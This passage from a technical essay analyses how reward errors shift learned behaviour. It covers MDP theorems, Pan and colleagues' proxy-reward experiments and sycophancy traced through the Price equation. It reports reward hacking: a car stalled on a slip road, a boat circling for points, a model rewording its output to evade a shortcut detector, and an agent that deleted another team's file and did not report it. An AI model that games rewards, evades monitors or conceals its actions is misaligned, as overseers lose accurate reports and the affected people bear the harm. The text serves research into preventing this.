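| below −1.6497 | 89.0% | 5.0 |

A designer who sets the penalty for each step too high therefore gets a robot that ends at −1 at least as often as intended. The size of the effect is uneven. Doubling the penalty from 0.75 to 1.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the chance of ending at −1 from 19% to 79%.

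We could have predicted the direction without solving the grid. If the robot ends at −1 with probability p after N moves on average, its expected reward is 1 − 2p + RN. Let p₁ and N₁ belong to the best policy for R₁, and p₂ and N₂ to the best policy for R₂, where R₁ < R₂ < 0. By the law about totals, N₂ ≥ N₁. Since the second policy is best at R₂,

2(p₁ − p₂) ≥ −R₂(N₂ − N₁) ≥ 0

So p₂ can't be higher than p₁. This holds from every starting square and doesn't require ordering the moves up, down, left and right. It holds because everything in the reward except the step penalty depends on which exit the robot reaches. The delivery robot's reward has no such link to safety, because it also includes a penalty for crossing carefully and a reward for each delivery.

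Alice Gao's (2021) lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, summarise the grid with the rule "the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy". The rule also fits the flooded street, where a larger bonus makes the rest of the day worth more. Gao's map for the lowest range of step rewards shows the robot in (3,2) still heading for +1, which is optimal only down to a step reward of −1.6497. Below that, the optimal move is straight into the adjacent −1 exit.

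A time limit can also change how much risk an agent takes. In the textbook, a robot in (3,1) with three moves left has to go up, past the −1 exit, to have any chance of reaching +1. With 100 moves left, it can go left and take the longer, safer route. A robot trained with too short a time limit may therefore take risks that the reward alone doesn't explain.

### Conditions that make the two effects agree

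To predict the action in each state, we need conditions under which the continuation effect never works against the immediate one. This is difficult because the designer doesn't choose the continuation value directly. It comes from solving the MDP. Smith and McCardle (2002), in *Structural Properties*, studied when such values are monotone, convex or supermodular. Serfozo (1976) and Lovejoy (1987) studied best actions that rise with the state. Prescott and Hopenhayn (1992) also studied these, applying Topkis's theory in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Stationary Distributions for Dynamic Economies*.

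*Stochastic Comparative Statics in Markov Decision Processes* (Light, 2020) extended this work to changes in the reward. Its theorem needs an order on the states, and the action has to be a single number. The conditions for a proxy r + εg are listed below. Those on the reward must hold for both the true reward and the proxy.

- A higher state never pays less for the same action. This rules out ranking states by their prospects alone, as when a heavy load earns a robot more on arrival but less on the way.
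- Moving to a higher action gains at least as much reward in a higher state as in a lower one. If safe places are high states and careful actions are high actions, this rules out precautions that pay off mainly in dangerous places.
- A higher state or a higher action makes the agent at least as likely to reach any given level or above at the next step. If survival is the higher state, this rules out counting an action as high when it's more likely to end the run.
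- A higher action improves those chances by at least as much from a higher state as from a lower one. This rules out repairs, which do more for a worn machine than for a new one.
- A higher state keeps every action that lower states allow and can only add higher ones. This rules out a robot that has to drive slowly when its load is most valuable.
- The error never falls as the action or the state rises. This rules out a speed bonus that stops once the robot is ahead of schedule, if being ahead counts as a higher state.

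The proof works backwards in time. Suppose the error adds more to the continuation value of high states than of low ones. A higher action leads to higher states, so the error adds more to its continuation value. The continuation effect therefore favours the higher action, as the immediate effect does. The remaining conditions ensure that the error also adds more to high states one step earlier, so we can repeat the argument for any number of steps.

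Light concludes that a larger ε never lowers the best action in any state or the average action at any future date. The second result is separate because the error also changes which states the agent visits. The theorem covers the discount factor too, so a more patient agent takes at least as high an action in every state.

The delivery robot violates these conditions however we order its actions and states. If crossing fast is the higher action and being able to continue is the higher state, the higher action leads to a lower state. If crossing carefully is the higher action instead, the transitions meet the conditions, but the bonus falls with the action and rises with the state. Counting a breakdown as the higher state also fails, because a broken robot earns nothing.

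Investment in capital is a standard problem that meets the conditions. Light studies it, as do Prescott and Hopenhayn. Suppose a firm decides each year whether to have a machine next year. Buying one costs 5, keeping one costs 1 and owning one brings in 1.5 a year, with γ = 0.9. A firm without a machine shouldn't buy, because the later profits are worth only 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 today. If the proxy overstates revenue by 10%, they appear to be worth 5.85, and the firm buys. A firm that already owns a machine keeps it in both cases, so the error raises the action in one state and leaves it unchanged in the other. The proxy doesn't change the immediate reward for buying, so the whole change comes from the continuation value.

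Even simple problems can fail the conditions. Suppose a robot's next position is its current position plus its action plus random noise. A larger action makes the robot more likely to end up beyond a given line, but this probability can't exceed 1, so the increase from a larger action must eventually shrink as the robot's position rises, which violates the fourth condition. Light avoids this problem by assuming, among other things, that the reward is convex in position, meaning each further metre is worth at least as much as the last. His theorem for this case covers changes in the noise but not in the reward. Convexity would also be an odd assumption in many safety problems, since a robot near a cliff usually gains most from its first metre away from the edge.

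### Best actions that rise with the state

It's easier to show that the best action rises with the state than that it rises with a reward error. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives the textbook conditions for the first result. They resemble Light's conditions but don't require higher actions to lead to higher states.

In the machine replacement problem, which Derman studied in 1963, an owner decides whether to keep running a machine or replace it. Suppose we rank the machine's condition from worn to new and count running it as a higher action than replacing it. Running costs less when the machine is in good condition, so the owner runs good machines and replaces worn ones, as the textbook result predicts. But running wears the machine out, so the higher action leads to lower states and Light's theorem doesn't cover an error in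 the reward. As in the delivery robot example, the error has opposing effects, because a bonus for each hour of running makes it more attractive to run a worn machine today but also more valuable to have a good one tomorrow.

Krishnamurthy later weakened the textbook conditions using interval dominance, which for single choices lets us skip comparisons that can't affect the best action. His version for MDPs tests neighbouring actions by comparing their rewards in a higher and a lower state, rather than under a new and an old objective. The chances of reaching high states must pass the same kind of test, with the same multiplier α for each step.

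One of his examples has four states and three actions. In state 2 the rewards for the three actions are 16, 22 and 18, and in state 3 they are 22, 23 and 20. Going from the lowest action to the highest gains 2 points in state 2 but loses 2 in state 3, which violates single crossing. Moving up one action at a time changes the reward by 6 and then −4 in state 2, and by 1 and then −3 in state 3. These steps still pass the test, with α = 1/6 for the first and α = 1 for the second, and the best action rises with the state.

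In another example, an investor chooses among managers who range from cautious to aggressive. When the investment is doing badly, a more aggressive manager brings a lower reward and makes a further fall more likely. When it's doing well, a more aggressive manager has the opposite effects. Krishnamurthy proves that under these conditions, the best choice of manager gets more aggressive as the investment does better. For any two neighbouring managers, the one who is better today is also better for the future, so the investor never has to choose between present and future reward. The example is therefore a poor guide to safety problems, where the risky action brings a higher reward now but puts the future at risk.

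This theorem doesn't cover reward errors either. We could treat the size of the error as a fixed part of the state, but the state would then have two parts, and Krishnamurthy's states lie on a single scale.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Krishnamurthy's tutorial, a wireless device has a fixed number of time slots to send some data packets. Each attempt carries a penalty, as does every packet still unsent at the end. The textbook conditions fail here, but he proves by a more elaborate argument that the device's readiness to transmit never decreases as the deadline approaches.

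### Failures that end the run

Safety problems with permanent failures rarely meet Light's conditions when the error rewards risk, because the riskier action leads to lower states. None of his applications, which include pricing, saving and investment, has an action that can permanently end the run. But some safety problems with permanent failures are simple enough to solve directly. The arguments from here on are short derivations, not published theorems.

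Suppose a robot may fail at each step and earns nothing more once it fails. If it survives, it faces the same next choice whichever action it took. Anything that raises the value of surviving then makes the robot more careful. The following table shows the effect of each of four changes to the reward.

| Change in the reward | Immediate effect | Effect through the value of surviving | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
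| Pay for each careful action | more careful | more careful | more careful |
| Deduct points for each risky action | more careful | less careful | either |
| Pay for each risky action | less careful | more careful | either |
| Deduct points for failing | more careful | less careful, but never by as much | more careful |

"More careful" here includes no change. Adding points for safe actions and deducting points for risky ones can have opposite effects. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot wants to give a bonus of 0.5 points for each risky action, so the robot should cross carefully. Deducting 0.2 points for each risky action reduces the bonus to 0.3, and the robot now crosses fast. The deductions make the rest of the day worth less, so the robot has less reason to avoid breaking down. If the designer instead adds 0.2 points for each safe action, including the careful crossing, that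 crossing is worth 7.2 and the fast one is still worth 6.9, so the robot crosses carefully. The two changes differ by 0.2 points for every action the robot takes, which matters because a robot that breaks down takes fewer actions.

Raising the penalty for failing can't favour the riskier action, because the robot can fail only once. A 10-point increase lowers the value of failing now by the full 10 points. It lowers the value of surviving by at most 10, and by less if the robot has a good chance of never failing.

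This argument no longer holds if different actions lead to different places. Suppose a robot earns 3 points more by taking a bridge than by taking a tunnel. The bridge has a 1% chance of failure and leads to a slope with a 10% chance, while the tunnel has a 5% chance and no danger afterwards. The total chance of failure is 10.9% by the bridge and 5% through the tunnel, so the robot takes the tunnel once the penalty for failure exceeds about 51 points. The heavier penalty raises the chance of failure on the first stretch from 1% to 5% but roughly halves the total. Most real robots face choices like this, since a route or a speed affects where they end up as well as whether they get there. For these robots, the designer can usually predict the direction of change only for the total chance of failure.

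### Irreversible actions and the choice of when to stop

The same reasoning applies to an irreversible action that the agent can take only once. Suppose a gardening robot's reward for felling a tree is 5 points too high. The robot gets the extra 5 points immediately if it fells the tree now, and later or never if it waits. The error therefore makes the robot fell the tree at least as early as it would under the correct reward, whatever state the garden is in.

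The prediction can fail if the robot can also get the excess reward without taking the irreversible action. Suppose the proxy rewards wood too highly, rather than felling. Felling the tree yields 100 kg once, while pruning it yields 10 kg a year, starting now. With γ = 0.95, pruning yields a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 kg. The excess reward for wood then makes the robot more likely to leave the tree standing.

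The easiest case is choosing when to stop. Suppose an agent can stop at any time for a payoff that the error doesn't affect, and the error never lowers the reward for continuing. A larger error can't lower the value of continuing in any state, and the value of stopping stays the same. So the agent continues in every state where it did before, and perhaps in some others. This result doesn't require the states to be ordered, and it holds even with failures and irreversible actions.

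Krishnamurthy's tutorial discusses a problem of this type called quickest detection. A monitor watches noisy measurements and decides when to announce that something has changed. It loses points for a false alarm and for each period of delay after the change. The state is the monitor's estimated probability that the change has already happened. If the designer sets the penalty for delay too low, the monitor waits at least as long from any given estimate as it would under the correct penalty. If the designer instead sets the penalty for false alarms too low, the monitor waits no longer than it would under the correct penalty. The monitor can raise only one alarm, and a later alarm is no more likely to be false, so setting the false-alarm penalty too low adds at least as much to the value of announcing now as to the value of waiting.

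These predictions cover only whether the agent stops. If the monitor can also choose between a cheap sensor and an accurate one while it waits, an error in the delay penalty could change that choice in either direction.

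## Simulated control tasks with deliberately wrong rewards

Most of the predictions so far come from problems small enough to solve exactly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment on larger problems in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They deliberately wrote nine wrong rewards, trained agents of varying capability on them and scored each agent on the intended reward. Because they chose the errors, we can ask what a designer could have predicted from the form of each error before training.

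The experiments used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, for example where a slip road joins a highway. In the pandemic simulator, based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent decides each day whether to tighten, relax or maintain social distancing, which has five stages. In the glucose simulator, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

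| Simulator | Proxy reward | Kind of error | Larger agents earned less true reward | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty for acceleration too low | wrong weight | no | no |
| Traffic | penalty for lane changes too low | wrong weight | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed instead of commute time | wrong concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed near the merge only | wrong scope | yes | yes |
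| Pandemic | penalty for health costs too low | wrong weight | no | no |
| Pandemic | political cost left out | wrong concept | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | weight on smooth movement too low | wrong weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting added | wrong concept | no | no |
| Glucose | health risk instead of cost | wrong concept | yes | no |

A reward with a wrong weight has the right terms but balances them wrongly. One with a wrong concept measures something other than what the designer means, and one with a wrong scope covers too small an area or too short a time. Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

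Larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones under three of the four wrong concepts but only one of the four wrong weights. The researchers picked the errors by hand and had no common scale for how large each error was, so this doesn't show that wrong concepts are generally worse. The theorems also don't cover comparisons between larger and smaller agents.

### A weight that is too low

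In one version of Riverraid, the true reward pays the agent for staying alive and penalises jerky movement. The proxy sets this penalty too low. Let F be the expected total reward for staying alive and S the expected total amount of jerkiness. If the intended penalty is w′ and the proxy uses a lower penalty w, then

true reward = F − w′S

proxy reward = F − wS

The same law that links a low collision penalty to more collisions implies that the best policy for the proxy has at least as much S, and at least as much F, as the best policy for the true reward. A designer could have predicted both before training.

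Pan and colleagues report the two rewards but not S. We can work out whether S rose or fell, because the proxy reward minus the true reward is (w′ − w)S. Early in training, both rewards rose. Later, the proxy reward rose while the true reward fell, so S must have increased. F must have increased too, since it equals the proxy reward plus wS. With more training, the plane therefore survived longer and flew more jerkily. Both changes are in the predicted direction, although they come from longer training and not from a change in the penalty.

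### Why other errors are harder to predict

A wrong weight changes the coefficient of one term in a fixed list. The error g in r + εg is then that single term, such as jerkiness, so a prediction about the total of g is easy to interpret.

We can write any other error in the same form by letting g be the whole difference between the proxy and the true reward. But if the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward instead penalises commute time, g is a weighted sum of average speed and commute time. The law guarantees only that this sum doesn't fall, so speed and commute time could both rise, or one could rise while the other falls.

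Leaving out a term is simpler, because it is the same as giving the term a weight of zero. Pan and colleagues class the pandemic proxy as a wrong concept, but it keeps the health and economic terms and drops only the political cost, so we can predict that optimising it will lead to at least as much political cost as optimising the true reward. In the experiment, the larger agent tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, while few people were in intensive care. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues point out that strict rules without visible signs of infection could cause unrest. Ranking the five stages of restrictions from lax to strict would not have given a clear prediction, because the larger agent was stricter early on without being strict on average.

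In the glucose task, the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't afford expensive treatment. An emergency visit for low blood sugar costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32. The proxy is a medical measure of risk. If this measure closely tracked emergency visits, the proxy would in effect leave out the price of insulin, so we would expect the agent to use more of it. The larger agents did use more insulin than the smaller ones. They reduced the risk, so a doctor might well call them safer, but their treatment cost more overall. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agents must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

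A reward with the wrong scope leaves out anything that happens outside the measured area. Suppose a city rewards an agent for reducing congestion on highways but not on local streets. We can predict at least as much congestion on local streets as under a reward that counts both. The traffic proxy in the experiment is harder to analyse because it measures speed instead of commute time and also covers only the area near the merge. We therefore can't predict from its form whether commute times will rise or fall. In practice, larger agents earned less true reward, and the drop was sudden.

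### The car that never merges

When Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down for them.

An invented example shows why this scores well. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 20 cars drive at 20 metres per second. If it stays on the slip road, the other 19 drive at 24 metres per second. Each car has 1,200 metres to travel, and the simulation ends after ten minutes.

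| Policy | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 m/s | 60 seconds |
| Stay on the slip road | 22.8 m/s | 77.5 seconds |

Stopping one car lowers the average speed by 1 metre per second no matter how long the car waits, but its commute keeps getting longer. The agent gains proxy reward by stopping the car whenever doing so lets the other 19 each drive more than about 1.05 metres per second faster.

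The agent chooses an acceleration, and ranking these actions beforehand in the obvious way, with braking safer than accelerating, would not have helped a designer catch this, because the stopped car would rank as very safe. Reversing the ranking would flag the stopped car, but also every car that brakes for a queue. Ranking policies by the longest time that any car waits on the slip road would be better, but a designer who had thought of this measure would probably have included it in the reward.

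Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without ranking actions, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. For this proxy, their three detectors gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

In four of the nine tasks, the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. One of them accompanies the shift from merging to waiting on the slip road.

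Behaviour can also change suddenly when a reward error grows, as in the grid where a slightly larger step penalty sends the robot to the −1 exit. In that case, the agent chooses from the same policies under a different reward, and the total of g can't fall. When an agent becomes more capable, the reward stays the same but the agent has more policies to choose from. The highest proxy reward it can get can't fall, because the old policies are still available, but the true reward can rise or fall. In the slip road example, if a slightly larger network lets the agent learn to wait there, average speed rises by 14% and the average commute gets 29% longer.

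The Milgrom–Shannon theorem covers changes in the set of available options only when they move the set up or down. Going from {medium} to {slow, medium, fast} does neither, and a larger network could likewise add options on both sides.

It isn't obvious why an agent would need a larger network to learn to wait. Small networks could probably represent that policy, since standing still seems simpler than merging and the trusted policy for this task had just one hidden layer of four units. But they didn't learn it in training. Pan and colleagues define capability by the policies an agent can effectively reach, which depends on training as well as network size.

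They also tested other kinds of capability. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic task, and more testing for infections in the pandemic task, lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so a developer who watched only the proxy would not have noticed. Reward hacking occurred even when the two rewards were strongly correlated. The correlation was positive in most of the tasks they checked, and negative only for the agent rewarded for average speed at the merge.

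To predict how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger, we need assumptions about how the policy changes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that stronger optimisation multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that rises along a single scale. It concludes that, under this assumption, any true reward changes direction at most once.

This is false. Suppose a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The table below describes the answers it writes.

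| Proxy score | Share of answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.099% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 1 |

The average true reward is 0.10 for n = 1, 0.95 for n = 50, 0.06 for n = 5,000 and 0.99 for n = 500,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold for this method if the true reward rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls beyond it.

### Strategies missing from the designer's list

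*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

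A designer who had ranked only ways of completing the course, from cautious to reckless, could not have placed this strategy in the ranking. The law about totals still predicts that a boat with too large a reward for hitting targets will hit at least as many as one with the correct reward, but it does not predict that the boat will do this by circling in a lagoon.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. With potential-based shaping and no discounting, the boat would have gained nothing by circling.

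In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger agents generally flew better and survived longer, which earned them points at checkpoints, so the wrong reward did no harm. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which let it stay alive without shooting.

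*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers usually fix by changing the reward, from faults in the environment, which they usually fix by changing the environment. The boat had a flawed reward, while the stopped plane exploited a fault in the simulator that reading the reward function would not have revealed.

### Increasing the flaw step by step

Researchers can vary the size of a reward error to test whether behaviour moves in one direction. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, uses a grid with pits that the agent should avoid. If the designer mistakenly gives a positive reward for falling into a pit, the best policy is to seek one out only when that reward is above 7.774. Agents did so in all ten training runs with a reward of 20. Imperfect training also produced the predicted change below this threshold, when an agent went for the pit at a reward of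 5.

The theory predicts that random grading errors leave the best policy unchanged until the error rates get too high. Suppose a program that grades answers accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − a − b more than a wrong one on average. As long as this difference is positive, the errors only rescale the reward and shift it by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy for one-off answers. If the difference is negative, wrong answers earn more on average.

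Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grading errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning but can also reduce final accuracy. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark when the grades for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.85% without errors. With 50% reversed, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and the model didn't learn. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, which the theory doesn't predict.

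Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. A right answer then still earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong answer with the trigger, whereas the two earn the same if the trigger always works.

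Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, varied a flaw in a grader without changing how often it made mistakes. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer to each problem. The accepted wrong answers ranged from a different one for each problem to the same one for all 64.

As the same wrong answer was accepted on more problems, the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 2.5% to 16.0%, compared with 12.8% before training. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 84.0%. With a KL penalty, the best policy would have kept the proportion at its original value in every case, because right answers and accepted wrong answers earn the same reward. The difference must therefore come from how the network learns. Training on problems where a wrong answer is accepted makes the network more likely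 to give it on other problems, while training on problems where it is rejected makes the network less likely to do so. The trend almost disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

The trend was upward in 10 of 11 combinations of training method and learning rate, and training diverged in the other. It was harder to predict whether training would raise or lower the proportion from its starting value. When all problems shared the same wrong answer, the proportion rose by 2.8 percentage points on average at one learning rate and by 60 points at a rate three times as high. Even at the lower rate, the results of ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

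Designers can also penalise cheating directly. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a language model as it writes code and deducts points when the model appears to be taking a shortcut. Strong penalties suppressed shortcuts, but weak ones did not. This is consistent with the law about totals, though that law doesn't cover cheating that the detector misses. When the detector was based on word frequencies, the model evaded it by changing its wording.

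### How much models differ on the same tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 AI models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

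OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than this uncertainty. Since every model faced the same scenarios, flaws in the tasks can't explain the gap. The theorems don't predict how these models should compare, because the models probably had very different training.

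Newer models don't necessarily cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, but according to CyberScoop the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results and with Wang and colleagues' view that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. However, Pan and colleagues enlarged the network but kept the reward the same. Companies can change both between releases, so better rewards or safety training could reduce cheating by more than greater capability increases it.

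## Language-model habits that shift during reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model may already agree with users, apologise a lot or write long answers. Training makes some of these habits more common and others rarer. The theorems about direction don't depend on the model's starting habits, because they compare only the best policies for two rewards. A rival method starts from those habits and doesn't require a lattice. It predicts the direction of change from a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.

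### Which responses gain from the error

A trait is any habit we can measure, and f(y) is the amount of it in response y. For example, f could be 1 for a response that flatters the user and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose the model answers a prompt once and trains on r + εg with a KL penalty of strength β. As in the abstention experiments, the best policy reweights the starting probabilities π₀(y):

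π_ε(y) = π₀(y) exp([r(y) + εg(y)]/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. When ε rises slightly, a response becomes more likely if it gains more than average from the error, and less likely if it gains less:

dπ_ε(y)/dε = π_ε(y)[g(y) − E(g)]/β

Multiplying by f(y) and adding up over all responses gives the change in the average trait:

dE(f)/dε = E(f × [g − E(g)])/β = Cov(f, g)/β

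The averages are over the responses of the model trained on r + εg, which equals the true reward when ε is zero.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a settings file. It can ask the user for permission, overwrite the file, or delete it and start again. Under the true reward, it does these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Asking has a riskiness of 0, while overwriting and deleting each have a riskiness of 1. A faulty grader adds ε points for overwriting and deducts 2ε for deleting. β is 1.

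The average riskiness is 0.5, the average of g is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the average of their product is also −0.1. The covariance is therefore −0.1 − 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, so a small error should make the agent slightly more careful.

| ε | Ask | Overwrite | Delete | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.502 | 0.333 | 0.165 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.463 | 0.069 | 0.532 |
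| 1 | 0.372 | 0.607 | 0.020 | 0.628 |

The prediction is right at ε = 0.1 and wrong at ε = 1. At first, the deduction for deleting outweighs the bonus for overwriting. But as the agent deletes less often, the deduction applies to fewer responses and the bonus to more. The risky share stops falling when ε is about 0.096 and rises above its original value at about 0.195. A designer who tested only a small error would conclude that the fault makes the agent safer.

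### When the sign holds for larger errors

We can also write the covariance as a sum over pairs of responses:

Cov(f, g) = ½ Σ π(y)π(y′)[f(y) − f(y′)][g(y) − g(y′)]

If responses with more of the trait always gain at least as much from the error as responses with less of it, every term is zero or positive, whatever the probabilities. The average trait then never falls as ε grows, for any true reward and any β. This is the upward tilt from the theory of ordered choices, with the responses ranked by the trait. The agent with the settings file doesn't meet this condition, because deleting is riskier than asking but gains less from the error.

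The two methods agree when the reward error consistently favours one direction. Otherwise, the covariance still predicts a direction of change, but the prediction depends on the starting probabilities and may hold only for small errors.

The trait g itself always passes the test, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. The law about totals therefore still holds under the KL penalty, meaning that a larger error never reduces the average amount of whatever it rewards.

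When a model answers many prompts, the designer must compute a separate covariance for each prompt and average them. Pooling all the responses first can give the wrong sign. Suppose a grader gives every answer to a casual question 10 extra points and deducts 1 point for an emoji on any question. Half the questions are casual, and the model uses emojis in 90% of its answers to those and 10% of the rest. Across all answers, the covariance between emoji use and the error is +1.75, because both are higher on casual questions. Within each question it is −0.09, so training makes emojis rarer.

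The earlier test for sycophancy uses the same formula but replaces g with the whole reward, so it compares a trained model with the untrained one instead of comparing two trained models.

### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have long used a more general version of this idea. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) explains that George Price's equation splits the change in a population's average trait into selection and transmission. Selection raises the average when individuals with more of the trait are fitter. Transmission covers systematic differences between ancestors and their descendants, such as those caused by mutation.

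Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for a language model, treating each pair of a prompt and a response as a member of the population. Let ω(y) be the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in E(f) = Cov(ω, f) + E(ω × Δf)

where Δf is the change in the response's own trait score. For a trait of the text, such as flattery, Δf is zero, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. For a trait of the model's internal activity, Δf may not be zero, since training can change how the model processes the same text.

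Suppose 20% of a model's responses flatter the user. A training step multiplies the probability of each flattering response by ω = 1.2 and that of every other response by ω = 0.95. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of flattering responses rises by that amount, to 24%.

This calculation does not use the reward. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training step, including one caused by a programming error. The formula for the KL penalty is the special case in which ω equals exp(εg/β) divided by its average. We therefore know ω before training and can use the equation to make a forecast.

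Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward, and a trait that the reward did not depend on. Training made the trait more common overall when it was more common among high-quality actions, and rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones. They call this effect trait hitchhiking. The name recalls genes that spread because they sit beside useful ones, and the paper gives the example of a fox-breeding programme that selected only for tameness but also produced floppy ears.

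### Hints that are sometimes right

In the main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control condition, each question came with a user's guess at the answer. The guesses were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The model earned a point for a right answer whether or not it agreed with the guess. Each condition had three training runs of 100 updates, each with a different random seed.

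In the sycophancy test, each model answered 512 questions twice, and the user suggested a different wrong answer each time. The score compares how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it and when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores the user's suggestions scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

| Accuracy of guesses in training | Runs that ended up copying almost every wrong guess |
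|---|---|
| no guesses | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

This reward has no error, since it depends only on whether the answer is right. The control models learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so doing the arithmetic gets more reward than copying, even when the guesses are right 90% of the time. A theorem about best policies would therefore predict almost no copying in any condition, and that prediction would have been wrong for at least five of the 15 runs with guesses.

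A covariance explains the pattern better. Suppose the model copies the guess in a share s of its answers, the guess is right with probability p, and the model's own working is right with probability a. The covariance between copying and reward is

s(1 − s)(p − a)

Copying spreads as long as the guesses are more accurate than the model's own arithmetic. If the accuracy of that arithmetic, a, was between 25% and 50% early in training, the covariance was positive in exactly the three conditions where copying took over. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

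It would also explain why the seeds differed. The model's arithmetic improves with practice, and once it is more accurate than the guesses, the covariance turns negative. But a model that copies 98% of the time rarely practises, and s(1 − s) has shrunk to about 0.02, so the push back towards arithmetic is weak. The outcome of each run therefore depends on whether the model learns to calculate before it learns to copy. Similarly, some models learn to abstain before they learn which questions they can answer. A designer could have used p and a to predict which conditions were dangerous, but not which runs would go wrong.

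The Price equation matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 in every condition, averaged over seeds. Since the equation is an identity, this mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough responses.

### Features inside the model

The other experiment concerned traits that readers can't see in the text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active on only some inputs. Soubki and colleagues used one to choose 15 features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base: five whose activity correlated with correct answers to word problems, five with wrong answers, and five with almost no relation to correctness. They trained the model to solve such problems for 20 steps, changing only the layers after the one where they measured the features. A given text therefore produced the same feature activity throughout training, so only selection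 could change the averages.

The features that went with correct answers generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers generally became less active. The neutral features mostly stayed near their starting levels. The changes levelled off after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

This is a forecast of direction because the researchers measured the correlations before training. The forecast might have been more accurate if they had measured them within each question. They pooled responses to different questions, so a feature that is active mainly on easy questions would correlate with correct answers even if it had nothing to do with solving them.

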